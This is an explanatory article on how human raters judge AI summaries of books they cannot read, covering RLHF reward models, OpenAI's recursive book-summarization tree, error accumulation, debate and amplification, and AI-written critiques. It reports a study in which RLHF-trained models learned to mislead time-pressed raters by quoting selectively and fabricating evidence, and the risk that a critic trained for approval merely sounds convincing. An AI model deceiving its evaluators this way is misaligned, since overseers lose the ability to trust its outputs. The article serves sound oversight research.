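# AI-written critiques for raters who cannot read the full source document

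## What a rater can judge without reading the source

Developers of language models rely on people to rate what the models write, both to train the models and to measure how good they are. When a model summarizes a book, a long report or a collection of documents, the rater often has no time to read the source. One proposed remedy is an AI-written critique, in which a second model with access to the source points out flaws in the summary for the rater to consider.

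A rater with fifteen minutes and a one-page summary of a 100,000-word novel can tell whether the summary reads well, but mostly has to guess whether the heroine really leaves her husband in the end or whether the summary omits a murder. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at the AI company OpenAI found in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* that their hired readers needed over 12 hours on average for a full book. At that pace, the rater could read about 2,000 words of the novel in fifteen minutes, or one-fiftieth of it.

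### How ratings train a model

A wrong guess matters because the ratings shape the next version of the summarizer. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) set out the procedure that the book project later followed. Raters first see a source with two summaries and choose the better one. The developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each summary a score, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that a rater prefers one to the other. Equal scores mean 50 percent, and a lead of 2 means about 88 percent. If the rater preferred summary A to summary B, training minimizes −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is the function that turns the gap into a probability. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the summarizer writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and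 an algorithm adjusts the summarizer to make high-scoring text more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model keeps the output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

The reward model receives the source as input, but it learns what counts as good only from the raters' choices. If raters cannot tell a true statement about the novel from an invented one, they will choose the invented one about as often, and the summarizer will get no reward for accuracy. It will still be rewarded for qualities raters can see on the page, such as fluency, a confident tone or plenty of detail, so reinforcement learning will produce more of these, and an invented detail may even score higher than a vague true statement.

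Raters and researchers can disagree even about short texts. Stiennon and colleagues cite an earlier project in which the hired raters liked the summaries but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. They trained their own raters closely, and these raters agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73 percent). But their sources were Reddit posts, which a rater can read in full. Better instructions do not help raters much when the source is a novel they have not read.

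Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured what happens when raters lack time. They gave raters 3 minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a passage. The raters could see the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so they had little chance of reading it properly. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, the procedure described above), raters approved the model's answers more often, by 6 to 9 percentage points depending on the reward model, but the answers were barely more accurate. In one of the two set-ups, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent, and their overall error rate reached 58.5 percent, worse than random guessing. The model had learned habits such as quoting selectively and making up evidence.

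The study shows that ordinary training can unintentionally make wrong text harder for a hurried reader to catch. It does not show that hurried ratings cause the problem, since one reward model was trained on judgments people made without a time limit and the other on general chat preferences. The models were also small by present standards, and the task was answering questions, not summarizing.

### Which criteria need the source

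Wu and colleagues gave their raters three main criteria. *Coverage* means that everything in the summary is important and nothing more important is missing. *Accuracy* means that everything in it faithfully reflects the source. *Coherence* means that the summary, read on its own, is not confusing, ambiguous or illogical. They added a fourth, *abstraction*, for summaries that describe larger arcs and themes instead of listing events, and let raters decide how much it should count. Current practice has changed little. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) has raters score informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, and *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) prompts a model, instead of people, to rate coherence, accuracy and coverage.

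By definition, a rater can judge coherence and conciseness from the summary alone. A rater can judge abstraction only in part. They can see that a paragraph describes the breakdown of a marriage rather than just listing quarrels, but they can't tell whether the marriage breaks down in the book.

A summary's accuracy depends on its individual claims, meaning each statement that can be checked. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, raters verify each claim against the source. A rater without the source can still look for contradictions within the summary and for conflicts with general knowledge, but general knowledge can mislead. OpenAI's project included a prequel to the *Hunger Games* novels, and the model's summary mentioned characters from the main trilogy who do not appear in the prequel. A rater who knew the trilogy but had not read the prequel would have taken those names as a sign that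 the summary was accurate.

Coverage is even harder to judge, because nothing in the summary shows what was left out. *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures it as the share of key questions about the source that can be answered from the summary. Writing those questions requires access to the source. Raters can occasionally spot an omission from common knowledge. One model in the OpenAI project summarized Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* without mentioning the presidency, which most raters would notice. They would have no such knowledge of an unfamiliar novel.

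An example from the same project shows that a rater without the source can notice an apparent contradiction but miss factual errors. In Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant*, a girl called Finn dies in a crash and watches over her family and friends as a ghost. In the model's summary, the crash kills Mo, Finn's best friend, who survives in the book. The summary also makes Finn's brother Oz the brother of a boy called Vance, and later places Mo at a wedding. A rater who hasn't read the book would probably object to the dead girl at the wedding, although a dead girl does watch over the living in this novel, and would have no reason to question the names.

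This summary has a *ground truth*, the correct verdict on a claim or a whole summary as established by people or procedures with full access to the source. Raters who had read the novel gave the model's summary 1.5 out of 7 for accuracy, 2 for coverage, 3 for coherence and 4.5 for abstraction. The best human-written summary got 7 for accuracy but only 3 for abstraction. Wu and colleagues chose the example to illustrate a low overall score, so it is not evidence of how common such summaries are. But the model's two lowest scores, for accuracy and coverage, are on the criteria that a rater without the book could not have assessed.

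When raters cannot read the source, researchers have often asked them only for what they can judge. *BookSum* (2021), a well-known collection of book summaries, had raters score factual accuracy on summaries of single paragraphs, with the paragraph in view. For summaries of chapters and whole books, raters scored fluency and coherence. *BooookScore* (2023) developed a way to judge the coherence of summaries of newly published books and left faithfulness to future work. Both are reasonable ways to save effort, but a book summary full of invented events could still score high under either.

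### What reading costs

The obvious alternative is to pay raters to read the full source. Wu and colleagues estimated that, for training, a person would have needed at least 12 hours to read each book and over 1 hour to write a summary. Their raters worked on smaller tasks instead, such as summarizing one short passage. The whole-book task took more than 50 times as long as one of these, so the labor needed for 100,000 labels on the smaller tasks would have covered at most 2,000 books.

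That estimate is for writing summaries. Each rating takes much less time, because someone who has finished a novel can compare many pairs of summaries of it. But raters can cover hardly any more books in the same time, because reading accounts for about twelve of the thirteen hours. For their final test, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 books in full, which at their average reading time comes to about a thousand hours.

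Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), working with newer models, still considered it impractical to have human judges read entire long documents from an unfamiliar domain. In *Learning to Summarize by Learning to Quiz*, they tested a summarizer made of several cooperating models on film scripts, books and government reports, but relied on automatic scores and AI judges for those documents. For the human evaluation, they recruited five doctoral students who had published on language processing and gave them 20 papers from that field, a kind of document the rest of the study did not use.

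Even these specialists, who had the paper at hand, may have judged the summaries partly by length, which a rater can see without reading the paper. They remarked that the new system's summaries were much longer than the others. The summaries averaged 2,084 words, against 982 for GPT-4o's. At full length, the system won 88 percent of comparisons with GPT-4o. With its summaries shortened to about 1,570 words, it won 65 percent. Some of that drop may reflect content lost in the shortening, and the study cannot separate that loss from the effect of length itself.

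Expert review takes a lot of time even when the documents are shorter than books. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) reports more than 120 hours of review for 200 summaries, an average of more than 36 minutes each. Nguyen and colleagues call evaluation the main bottleneck in summarization research. They built a test set from 30 patents, using only each patent's abstract and the section that defines its legal scope.

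*LongNovel* (2026), a test of how well models detect invented content in summaries of novels, notes that models still invent content even when they can take in a whole novel at once. Catching these inventions often requires comparing chapters that are far apart. Here too, people worked mostly on pieces of the text. To establish a ground truth, the researchers had 16 annotators summarize Chinese novels in units of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens and then joined the results. Two people checked 204 of the finished summaries by hand.

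### The proposals of 2018

OpenAI's announcement of its book project, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), treats the unread book as one case of a wider problem, which is that people find it harder to notice subtle faults in models' results as the work becomes more complex. The main ideas for helping them come from three 2018 papers. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed *iterated amplification*. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, the person combines the answers, and the model trains on the result. With a very long text, each easier question should require a smaller part of it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed *recursive reward modeling*, in which models trained on easier tasks help the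 user to rate a model on a harder one. In their example, a user who would otherwise have to read a model's fantasy novels to rate them gets help from an assistant that summarizes the plot, checks the grammar and describes how the characters develop. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed *debate*, in which two models argue against each other before a human judge. The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the answer is a 100-page summary, the debaters show the judge only small parts. None of the three papers tested its idea on people judging long texts. The amplification experiments used toy problems with a hand-written program in the person's place, and the debate experiment used images of handwritten digits.

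Irving and colleagues also imagined a simpler system that gives answers and points out flaws in answers. Later work calls the part that points out flaws a *critic*. Here, a critic is a model that can read the source and writes critiques for the rater. A *critique* is a statement in ordinary language that names a specific flaw in a summary. For the summary of *In an Instant*, a critic could write that Mo survives the crash and that the girl who dies is Finn. The rater would then know which claim to doubt, but would still need some part of the novel to check whether the critic is right.

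## Judging a book summary from summaries of its parts

When a rater has no time to read a book, the developer can give them something shorter to check its summary against, such as summaries of the book's parts. In OpenAI's book project, Wu and colleagues had a model write these. The model summarized short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. A rater judged one step at a time and had to read only a few pages for each.

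### From 200 passages to one summary

A program first cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens (some 450 words), at paragraph breaks where possible. An average book yields about 200 passages, and the model summarizes each in at most 128 tokens. The program then joins these summaries in order, 10 to 13 at a time, and the model summarizes each joined text in at most 192 tokens, which gives about 20 first-level summaries. In the next round, the program joins up to 8 first-level summaries at a time and the model summarizes each group, which leaves about three second-level summaries. The model turns those into a final summary of at most 384 tokens (a little under 300 words). A very long book gets another round.

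Wu and colleagues describe the structure as a tree in which each summarization task is a node. The leaves, at height 0, are the only tasks in which the model reads the book's text, and they make up about nine in ten nodes. The final summary is usually at height 3.

A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so the model also received earlier summaries from the same level of the tree. When it summarized pages 5 and 6, for example, it got the text of those pages and the most recent summaries of pages 1 to 4. The passage, the earlier summaries and the new summary all had to fit into 2,048 tokens, the limit of the GPT-3 models used. The researchers also tried giving the model the earlier text itself, but the results were worse because so little of it fit.

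The program chooses where to cut the text by rule, with some randomness and without regard to the plot. Moving the cuts alone produced noticeably different summaries of the same book.

### What the rater sees

At a leaf, the rater saw the passage, the earlier summaries and two candidate summaries, and chose the better candidate. Higher up, the joined summaries replaced the passage. Raters usually compared three candidates in pairs so that they had to read the input only once. For a leaf, they needed about two and a half minutes to read and a minute and a half per comparison. They also gave each summary a score from 1 to 7. Raters were instructed to judge how well each summary used its length, so that longer summaries would not win automatically.

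Raters had to treat their input text as the truth, even when a model had written it. Suppose that a leaf summary of *In an Instant* wrongly has Mo die in the crash. A rater one level up reads that summary and two candidate summaries based on it. If one candidate repeats the error and the other has Mo survive, the rater should count the first as accurate and mark the second as wrong, even though Mo survives in the novel.

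Training has the same limitation, because it rewards the model at each node separately and passes no reward or penalty between nodes. If a leaf summary ruins the final summary, the model receives no penalty for that at the leaf, and at the top it receives full reward for repeating the error faithfully.

Wu and colleagues describe a better rule in an appendix. The rater at every node would judge the summary against the whole passage of the book it covers. The rater would use the summaries from below only as an aid, and could open the book when they were contradictory or confusing. The score at the top would then measure the quality of the book summary itself. The researchers thought this would work especially well if the model could also answer questions about the text. They chose the simpler rule because their models could take in so little text, and because the better one would have complicated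 their software and made the raters' work harder.

The better rule would have caught some errors, but probably not all. A rater who opens the book only when something looks confusing will not open it for a plausible error, such as Mo's death in a car crash.

### What people who had read the books thought

For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books published in 2020 according to Goodreads, so that the model could not have been trained on them. The two readers of each book wrote their own summaries before rating the models' summaries and each other's. They agreed nearly 80 percent of the time on which of two model summaries was better.

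Over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, which OpenAI describes as similar to the average human-written summary, and over 15 percent scored 5. The model's average score was still far below the human average. Full-book summaries also scored lower than summaries at any single level of the tree, which raters compared only with their direct input. The researchers attribute this to errors accumulating from level to level.

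The readers' most frequent and serious complaint was that the model confused characters and credited them with each other's actions. The researchers suspect that joining summaries made this worse, because a pronoun that is clear in one summary can seem to refer to the wrong person when another summary comes before it. Readers also complained that the model focused too much on the earlier parts of a book and mishandled flashbacks.

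Only six of the 40 books were nonfiction, but they included four of the five with the highest average ratings. Six books are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that the method may suit long reports better than novels, since a chapter of a report often makes sense on its own.

### How small errors add up

Suppose each summarization step keeps a given fact correct with probability 0.95. In a tree of height 3, the fact goes through four steps: the leaf, two intermediate levels and the final summary. If the steps are independent and no later step repairs an earlier error, the fact is correct in the final summary with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. If the final summary contains ten such facts, about two will be wrong on average, and all ten will be right only about 13 percent of the time. Yet a rater who compares any one node's summary with its input will find about 95 percent of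 the facts correct, and would have good reason to be satisfied.

In the example, even a perfectly careful rater of the final summary would miss about three-quarters of the wrong facts. 18.5 percent of facts end up wrong, but the last step introduces only 4.3 points of that. The other 14.3 points come from earlier steps. Those errors are already in the input to the last step, so the rater has to count them as accurate. To keep 95 percent of facts correct overall, each step would have to keep almost 99 percent correct.

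The figure of 0.95 is an assumption, and real errors don't follow such a simple pattern. A later step may leave out a wrong fact, which does not reduce accuracy. An error can also spread to later summaries at the same level, because each summary serves as background for the ones that follow. In the project's summary of *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo buys poison to kill Juliet at her grave, but in the play he means to kill himself. The error may come from a single passage in which Romeo tells the poison that he must use it at Juliet's grave. The line is ambiguous to anyone who has only that passage, and no higher-level summary corrected the error.

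Errors in lower-level summaries also make the ratings less reliable. Wu and colleagues found that raters agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. They suggest this as one possible reason that training on all levels of the tree brought no improvement over training on the opening of each book, but they could not determine the cause.

One remedy is to give the model text from the book again at the higher levels. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, gave a model passages copied from the source along with the summaries it had to merge. They checked each claim in summaries of one novel. With the best method of choosing passages, 72.7 percent of the claims were correct, compared with 59.1 percent for ordinary merging. When the passages replaced the summaries, only 48.8 percent were correct, so the summaries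 of parts were clearly useful.

One novel is weak evidence, but an automatic comparison with the facts in expert-written summaries of 194 recent books also favored the supported summaries. They scored 45.6 points, compared with 42.2 for ordinary merging. All of these tests used one family of models, Llama 3.1. They also cover only the model's part of what Wu and colleagues had in mind, because Ou and Lapata did not test whether raters judge better when they too can see the passages.

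### What a rater at a node cannot see

Some failures would remain even if every rater did their work perfectly. Wu and colleagues give an example from *Pride and Prejudice*, in which someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A rater with the same passage could not tell that this was wrong, and the model then treated the proposal as fact in the next level of summary.

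In a mystery novel, a muddy boot in chapter 2 may identify the murderer in chapter 30, but someone rating a summary of chapter 2 does not know that. The instructions told raters to penalize unimportant details, so a rater who follows them will prefer the summary without the boot, and that preference teaches the model to leave out the clue.

A theme can also disappear because it is spread too thinly. Wu and colleagues mention a growing love or resentment that shows only in small details over many chapters. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so the model has nothing from which to infer the theme when it writes the final summary. The theme is lost even though every rater was right to accept the summary they judged.

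Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, offer a formula that separates such losses from ordinary mistakes. They measure how much of the ideal score a system keeps when it splits up a text and merges the results:

ρ(system) = ρ(task) × ρ(aggregator) × ρ(model)

Each factor lies between 0 and 1. The model factor falls when the model makes mistakes on the separate pieces, and the aggregator factor falls when it merges them badly. The task factor is the share of the ideal score that would remain if both jobs were done as well as possible. If each factor is 0.9, the system keeps about 73 percent of the ideal score. A rater at a node can find mistakes in a piece or a merge, but not losses in the task factor, such as the muddy boot and the slow resentment, because those come from splitting the text at all.

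The size of that loss depends on the task. Xu and colleagues tested models from 2024 on texts of 128,000 tokens. Splitting the text hurt performance when the model had to identify a speaker whose name was masked in a long script, because the evidence was scattered throughout it. For summarization, splitting worked better than a single pass. But they scored each summary by how many words it shared with a reference summary, and a summary can share nearly all of the reference's words and still be wrong about who marries whom.

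### The case for the method

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the book study, has defended the approach by arguing that the human effort it needs stays constant as books get longer, or grows only with the logarithm of their length. A node takes about as long to rate in a 1,000-page novel as in a short one. The longer book has more nodes, but people need to rate only a sample of them. If each new level joins eight summaries, a book eight times as long needs only one more level.

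The results support this part of the case, because raters' judgments on the opening of each book carried over to chapters that no rater had looked at during training. One version of the model was trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and the summary that joins them, which is about 6 percent of an average book. People who had read the whole books rated its summaries about as highly as those of the model trained on all levels.

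At 0.95 per step, adding a fifth level lowers the share of correct facts from 81 to 77 percent, a modest loss for a book eight times as long. Whether the ratings reward the right thing matters more, and keeping effort constant helps little if the raters cannot see the errors that readers mind most.

Christiano accepted that the method would produce worse summaries than training a model on the whole task, and said the project should probably have tried a more sophisticated way of dividing the work. If a character in chapter 2 is missing from the summary of chapter 1, the model should be able to query a model that has read chapter 1 to find out who the character is.

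A small experiment in the book study suggests that questions help. Wu and colleagues took 100 questions about books and film scripts and found that they could answer 10 fully and another 12 partly from the ordinary final summary. They then gave the model the question at every step of the tree, so that it could keep whatever was relevant. With this change, 29 of the resulting summaries contained a correct answer and 8 a partial one. The true rates are probably higher, since many of the questions seemed to be about a different text. However, each question requires a new run through the entire book.

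### One pass or many

Newer models no longer need a tree of summaries for most books. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 the full text of 25 classics in a single prompt. Both models accept about a million tokens, and the longest of the books, *The Count of Monte Cristo*, is nearly 600,000. A model given the whole book can recognize that the request in *Pride and Prejudice* is for a dance and, at least in principle, connect the boot with the murderer.

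Fu and colleagues had the models summarize the same books from memory, without the text. Summaries based on the text were judged better on average, but for a few books, including *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the ones from memory often did better. Gemini's summaries of *The Divine Comedy* sometimes broke off before the end. Like a rater who has not read the book, the AI judges saw only two summaries and had to choose the more complete one, so an invented event, such as a duel, would have counted as extra content. The researchers examined some summaries of four books themselves and mostly agreed with the judges, which is reassuring but covers little of the material.

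Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 novels with summaries by nine models, each able to take in at least half a million tokens. The researchers matched each sentence of a summary to the chapters it described. The human summaries drew on the different parts of a novel fairly evenly. Most of the models gave more weight to the ending, especially when they had the full text rather than only the title and author. Wu and colleagues' readers had complained of the opposite tendency, too much attention to the early chapters, and a rater who has not read the novel would not notice either one.

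Summarizing in stages was still in use in 2025. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) does it in two ways for books that exceed a model's limit. One merges summaries level by level, much as in the OpenAI project, and the other revises a single running summary after each new piece of text. *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (2025) also builds its overview of a work of fiction from summaries of the pieces.

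Companies often do not disclose the methods behind their commercial products. Amazon (2025) offers recaps for thousands of best-selling English-language Kindle e-books, including one that stops at the page the reader has reached. According to Engadget's *Amazon will use AI to generate recaps for book series*, a spokesperson said that the company makes them with generative AI and moderators. Amazon did not describe the technology in its own post, so it is unclear whether the model processes each book in one pass.

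### Finding the passage without a tree

A rater can check a claim in the final summary by tracing it down the tree. To check that Mo dies in the crash, for example, the rater looks through the second-level summaries for the one that mentions it, then through the summaries below that one, and so on down to a passage of the novel. By the length limits given above, this takes about 5,000 tokens of reading at most, or 4 percent of an average book. The rater then knows whether the claim is true and, if not, which step went wrong. Wu and colleagues say that this works for a relatively isolated fact. It would not work for a claim about a theme, which may rest on dozens of passages.

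A summary made in one pass has no such trail, and rebuilding one is difficult. When Hicke and colleagues matched summary sentences to chapters, two expert readers did not always agree (their agreement was 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Looking for chapters with similar vocabulary hardly worked, scoring 22 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of proposed matches that are right with the share of right matches that are found.

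A rater who knew the right chapters would still have a lot to read. Each sentence in the summaries by GPT-5.4, one of the strongest models in the study, matched 2.7 chapters on average. That is about 12,000 tokens per sentence at the novels' average chapter length, and GPT-5.4's summaries averaged 49 sentences.

The model's internal workings also don't reliably show which chapters a summary sentence describes. Hicke and colleagues looked at which chapter a small open model, Qwen 3.5 (9b), gave the most weight while it wrote each sentence. The sentence described that chapter in 63 percent of cases. For the novel with the most chapters (51), it did so in 25 or 33 percent of cases, depending on the instructions.

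A developer could build a tree of summaries afterwards and give it to the rater along with the one-pass summary. But the one-pass summary did not come from that tree, so if the two differ on, for example, who died in a crash, either could be wrong, and the rater would need to check the book.

The most practical option is to have another model do the searching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best in the matching test, with a score of 88. It received the whole summary and one chapter at a time, because the researchers feared that a full novel would bring back the weaknesses they were studying. This takes an average of 32 requests per novel, which cost much less than twelve hours of a person's time. The rater then depends on a second model to find the right chapter. If it picks the wrong one, the rater won't find the event there and may reject a true claim.

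## Critiques that point a rater to a flaw

To verify a whole summary, a rater needs to find the right passage for every claim. A critic reduces this work to checking the claims the critic flags as wrong. Suppose a summary of a 100,000-word novel makes 20 claims and one is false. Without help, the rater may have to read the whole book to find the false one. If a critique cites page 212 as proof that the third claim is false, the rater has one page to read. At the pace of the readers in OpenAI's book project, a 300-word page takes a little over two minutes, so a rater with fifteen minutes could check six such critiques.

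### Why checking can be easier than finding

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, compare pointing a rater to a flaw with problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One example, which they also used as a test task, is 3-SAT. The solver gets a long list of conditions, each involving three variables, and must set every variable to true or false so that all the conditions hold. Finding a solution can take a very long search, but anyone can check a proposed one by going through the list once. Checking a critique is quicker still, because the critique names one condition that fails and the checker looks only at that condition's three variables.

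The comparison treats the person as a checker with limited time and the model as a solver with unlimited computing power. If people have to demonstrate a task, the model can learn only what they can do themselves. If they evaluate answers instead, it can also learn tasks whose solutions they recognize but could not produce. With a critic, people no longer need to evaluate the answer directly. They only need to recognize a valid critique, and an answer a counts as good if

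for every critique c, V(a, c) = 0,

where V(a, c) is 1 if the person finds the critique valid and 0 otherwise. In complexity theory, asking whether such an answer exists is one level above asking whether a solution exists that people can check directly. A model that criticizes critiques would add another level.

In the theory, however, the checker can always read the whole problem, while a rater cannot read the whole novel. A critique therefore saves the rater work only if the rater can check it against a small part of the source. Saunders and colleagues add that evaluating an answer is not always easier than producing one. For example, judging a plan for solving climate change may require answers to complex economic questions, which may depend on predictions about the effects of climate change.

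Experiments with people give the idea some support. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, had 32 graduates answer exam questions, judge pairs of other participants' answers, or judge pairs of those judgments. On Chinese reading comprehension, accuracy rose from 72 percent for answering to 79 percent for judging answers and 84 percent for judging the judgments, while the average time fell from 18 to 10 minutes. But people at the later stages could draw on others' work. When the researchers adjusted for this by taking a majority vote among several people at each earlier stage, answering reached 80 percent and judging answers reached 84, so the last stage brought no further gain. The experiment also used exam passages that participants had time to read.

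### What it takes to confirm a flaw

How much reading a critique saves a rater depends on the kind of flaw it points out. In a made-up novel, for example, a doctor named Clara returns to her home town after her father, a mill owner, dies.

The summary says that Clara sells the mill to her brother, but in chapter 24 she signs it over to the workers. The page where she signs is a *deciding passage*, a short excerpt that is enough to settle whether a claim is true. There is always a deciding passage for a claim that the text contradicts in one place, provided that the excerpt includes whatever might change its meaning. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a few lines would mislead. A summary describes the narrator of a Valentine's Day story as dreaming of finding love. He says that a woman's heart was his, but a few lines later he kills her and cuts out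 her heart to eat it.

The summary also says that Clara studied medicine in Edinburgh, which has no support anywhere in the novel. A single sentence about her student days there would refute a critic who points this out, but to confirm the критique the rater would have to read all 100,000 words. Searching an electronic copy for "Edinburgh" would help, but no search term would settle whether Clara ever regrets becoming a doctor. The rater can't look up either point outside the novel, because Clara is an invented character. In *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (2024), by contrast, annotators searched the internet to find out whether unsupported statements were true.

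To check a claim that a summary omits something important, the rater needs to see the passage and judge whether it belongs in the summary. Suppose the summary leaves out a fire in chapter 18 that kills the foreman. The rater can confirm the omission by reading the page with the fire and the summary, but whether the summary should mention the fire depends on the rest of the book. The omission is serious if Clara gives up the mill because of the foreman's death, and hardly matters if nobody mentions him again. The critic can point to a second passage in which Clara explains her decision, but the rater still has to weigh the fire against other events they have not read about.

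People can be inconsistent in judging critiques even when they have the text. In one example from Saunders and colleagues, a summary of a story about a world with an eighth day did not mention a group called the Transitioners. The model wrote three almost identical critiques pointing this out. Human raters marked one as helpful and the other two as unhelpful.

Finally, the summary may get the overall emphasis wrong even if every claim in it is true. It might present the novel as a love story between Clara and a schoolteacher, when most of the book is about her quarrel with her brother over their father's debts. A critic can list the chapters about the quarrel, and the rater can look at a few of them, but no single chapter shows what the whole book is about. *Reading Between the Chapters* (2026), a study of question answering about books, includes a similar question about how the keeping and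 breaking of secrets organizes *The Railway Children*. Its annotators had the book at hand when they scored the answers.

*FABLES* (2024), in which people assessed 130 summaries of 26 books, found that all the models tested often left out key events, details and themes. A single page helps the rater least with omissions like these.

### What happened when raters saw critiques

Saunders and colleagues ran their main experiment at OpenAI on topic-based summaries, which cover one aspect of a text, such as what a story says about a character's disappearance. The texts were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web articles of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens (roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words). The critic was a language model trained to imitate critiques by OpenAI's hired raters. It had also written some of the summaries it critiqued.

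Raters had to write as many different critiques of a summary as they could think of. They had no time limit and were told to read only as much of the text as necessary. In half of the conditions, they also saw up to eight distinct critiques from the model, along with the model's estimate of how helpful each one was. They could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it. They also scored the summary from 1 to 7.

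The summaries came from the model, from people doing the task honestly, and from the same people deliberately planting a flaw that was hard to notice. Raters judged each kind of summary with and without assistance, which made six conditions. Six raters, none of whom had seen the text before, each took one condition.

Assisted raters found about 50 percent more critiques. Most of their critiques came directly from the model, and they edited only 15 percent of those they adopted. With assistance, raters found at least one flaw in 78 percent of the model's summaries, up from 54 percent without it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9. Minor critiques and critiques about coverage increased the most, but raters also reported more major and critical flaws, and modestly more inaccuracies.

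These increases could mean that raters accepted whatever the model suggested. The planted flaws provide a better test, because the people who planted them knew what was wrong. Assisted raters found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time and unassisted raters 27 percent, each with a standard error of 5 points. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71 percent of critiques from assisted raters to be valid, compared with 73 percent from unassisted raters, so assistance barely changed the share of bad critiques.

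Assisted raters still reported more invalid critiques, because they reported more critiques overall. Valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per misleading summary. Combined with the shares above, these figures imply that invalid critiques rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. If the same happened with the model's own summaries, part of the fall in their ratings was undeserved.

In one published example, a misleading summary of a text about the duties of Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs said that the ministry prevents offenses by judges. This was a planted error with no support in the text. The unassisted rater missed it and complained only that the summary left out other duties, while the assisted rater adopted a critique from the model that named it. Someone without the text could not have confirmed that critique from a single passage, because doing so requires checking that nothing in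 the whole text supports the claim.

The evidence is weaker for comparisons between summaries, which developers often use for training. Saunders and colleagues first tested whether critiques helped people compare answers, using the combined verdict of five unassisted people as the ground truth. Human-written critiques produced a statistically significant improvement. Model-written critiques produced a small improvement that could have been chance, and the researchers dropped this version of the experiment because it needed much more labeling to show an effect.

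When people compared critiques, they agreed with each other about 75 percent of the time, the same as when they compared answers. This also counts against the idea that critiques are easier to judge, because agreement should have been higher if judging a critique were much easier than judging a summary.

### From ten minutes to a whole book

The experiment shows that critiques help people notice more flaws in texts they can read, but not that critiques reduce how much people need to read. Assisted raters took about as long as unassisted ones, and OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) puts the time needed to evaluate a summary at only about ten minutes. The books in OpenAI's earlier project averaged about 120,000 tokens, more than 30 times as many as the longest text in this experiment.

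Raters in the experiment could check the whole text if they doubted a critique. A rater who has only fifteen minutes with a novel has to rely much more on the critic. Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one. For example, a critic might write that Clara gives the mill to the workers, not to her brother, and the rater couldn't tell from that sentence whether it corrects an error or introduces one.

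Many critiques do not tell the rater what to look for. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) examined critiques in OpenAI's released test data, which contain 1,728 samples, and found more than 47 percent of them non-constructive. One asked for a fuller description of a character called Stephen but gave no information to add. Such a critique can be correct, but to check it, the rater would have to find out what the source says about Stephen. A critique is much more useful to a rater who has not read the source if it states the missing or correct fact and where to find it, ideally with a quotation that a program can match against the text.

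The OpenAI critic was also fairly harmless because it was trained only to imitate people, so it was unlikely to write critiques that no human rater would have written. A critic trained with reinforcement learning for raters' approval could instead learn to sound convincing, as the question-answering models did in the 2024 study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues.

Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though flaws in those summaries were harder to point out. They saw no strong reason to expect this to always hold, and they found signs that models detect some flaws that their critiques leave out.

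### Has anyone tried it with books?

Saunders and colleagues named book-length question answering as a possible next step, along with coding, mathematics and riddles. A later OpenAI study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), examined critiques of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases.

No published study appears to have repeated the summary experiment with book-length sources. *UniSumEval* (2024) gave annotators AI assistance because long texts are hard to check, but it counts any text over about 900 words as long.

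Subbiah and colleagues ran the closest repeat, using 96 summaries of short stories from Reddit. The stories averaged 767 words, about six minutes of reading at the pace of OpenAI's book readers. GPT-4 suggested several possible errors in each summary, and three raters read the suggestions before deciding whether the summary was accurate. Three other raters checked each summary sentence by sentence without suggestions, and three of the researchers made their own assessment. The researchers removed false alarms from the assisted raters' reports, then combined the errors from all three methods into a ground truth, which showed errors in 60 of the 96 summaries.

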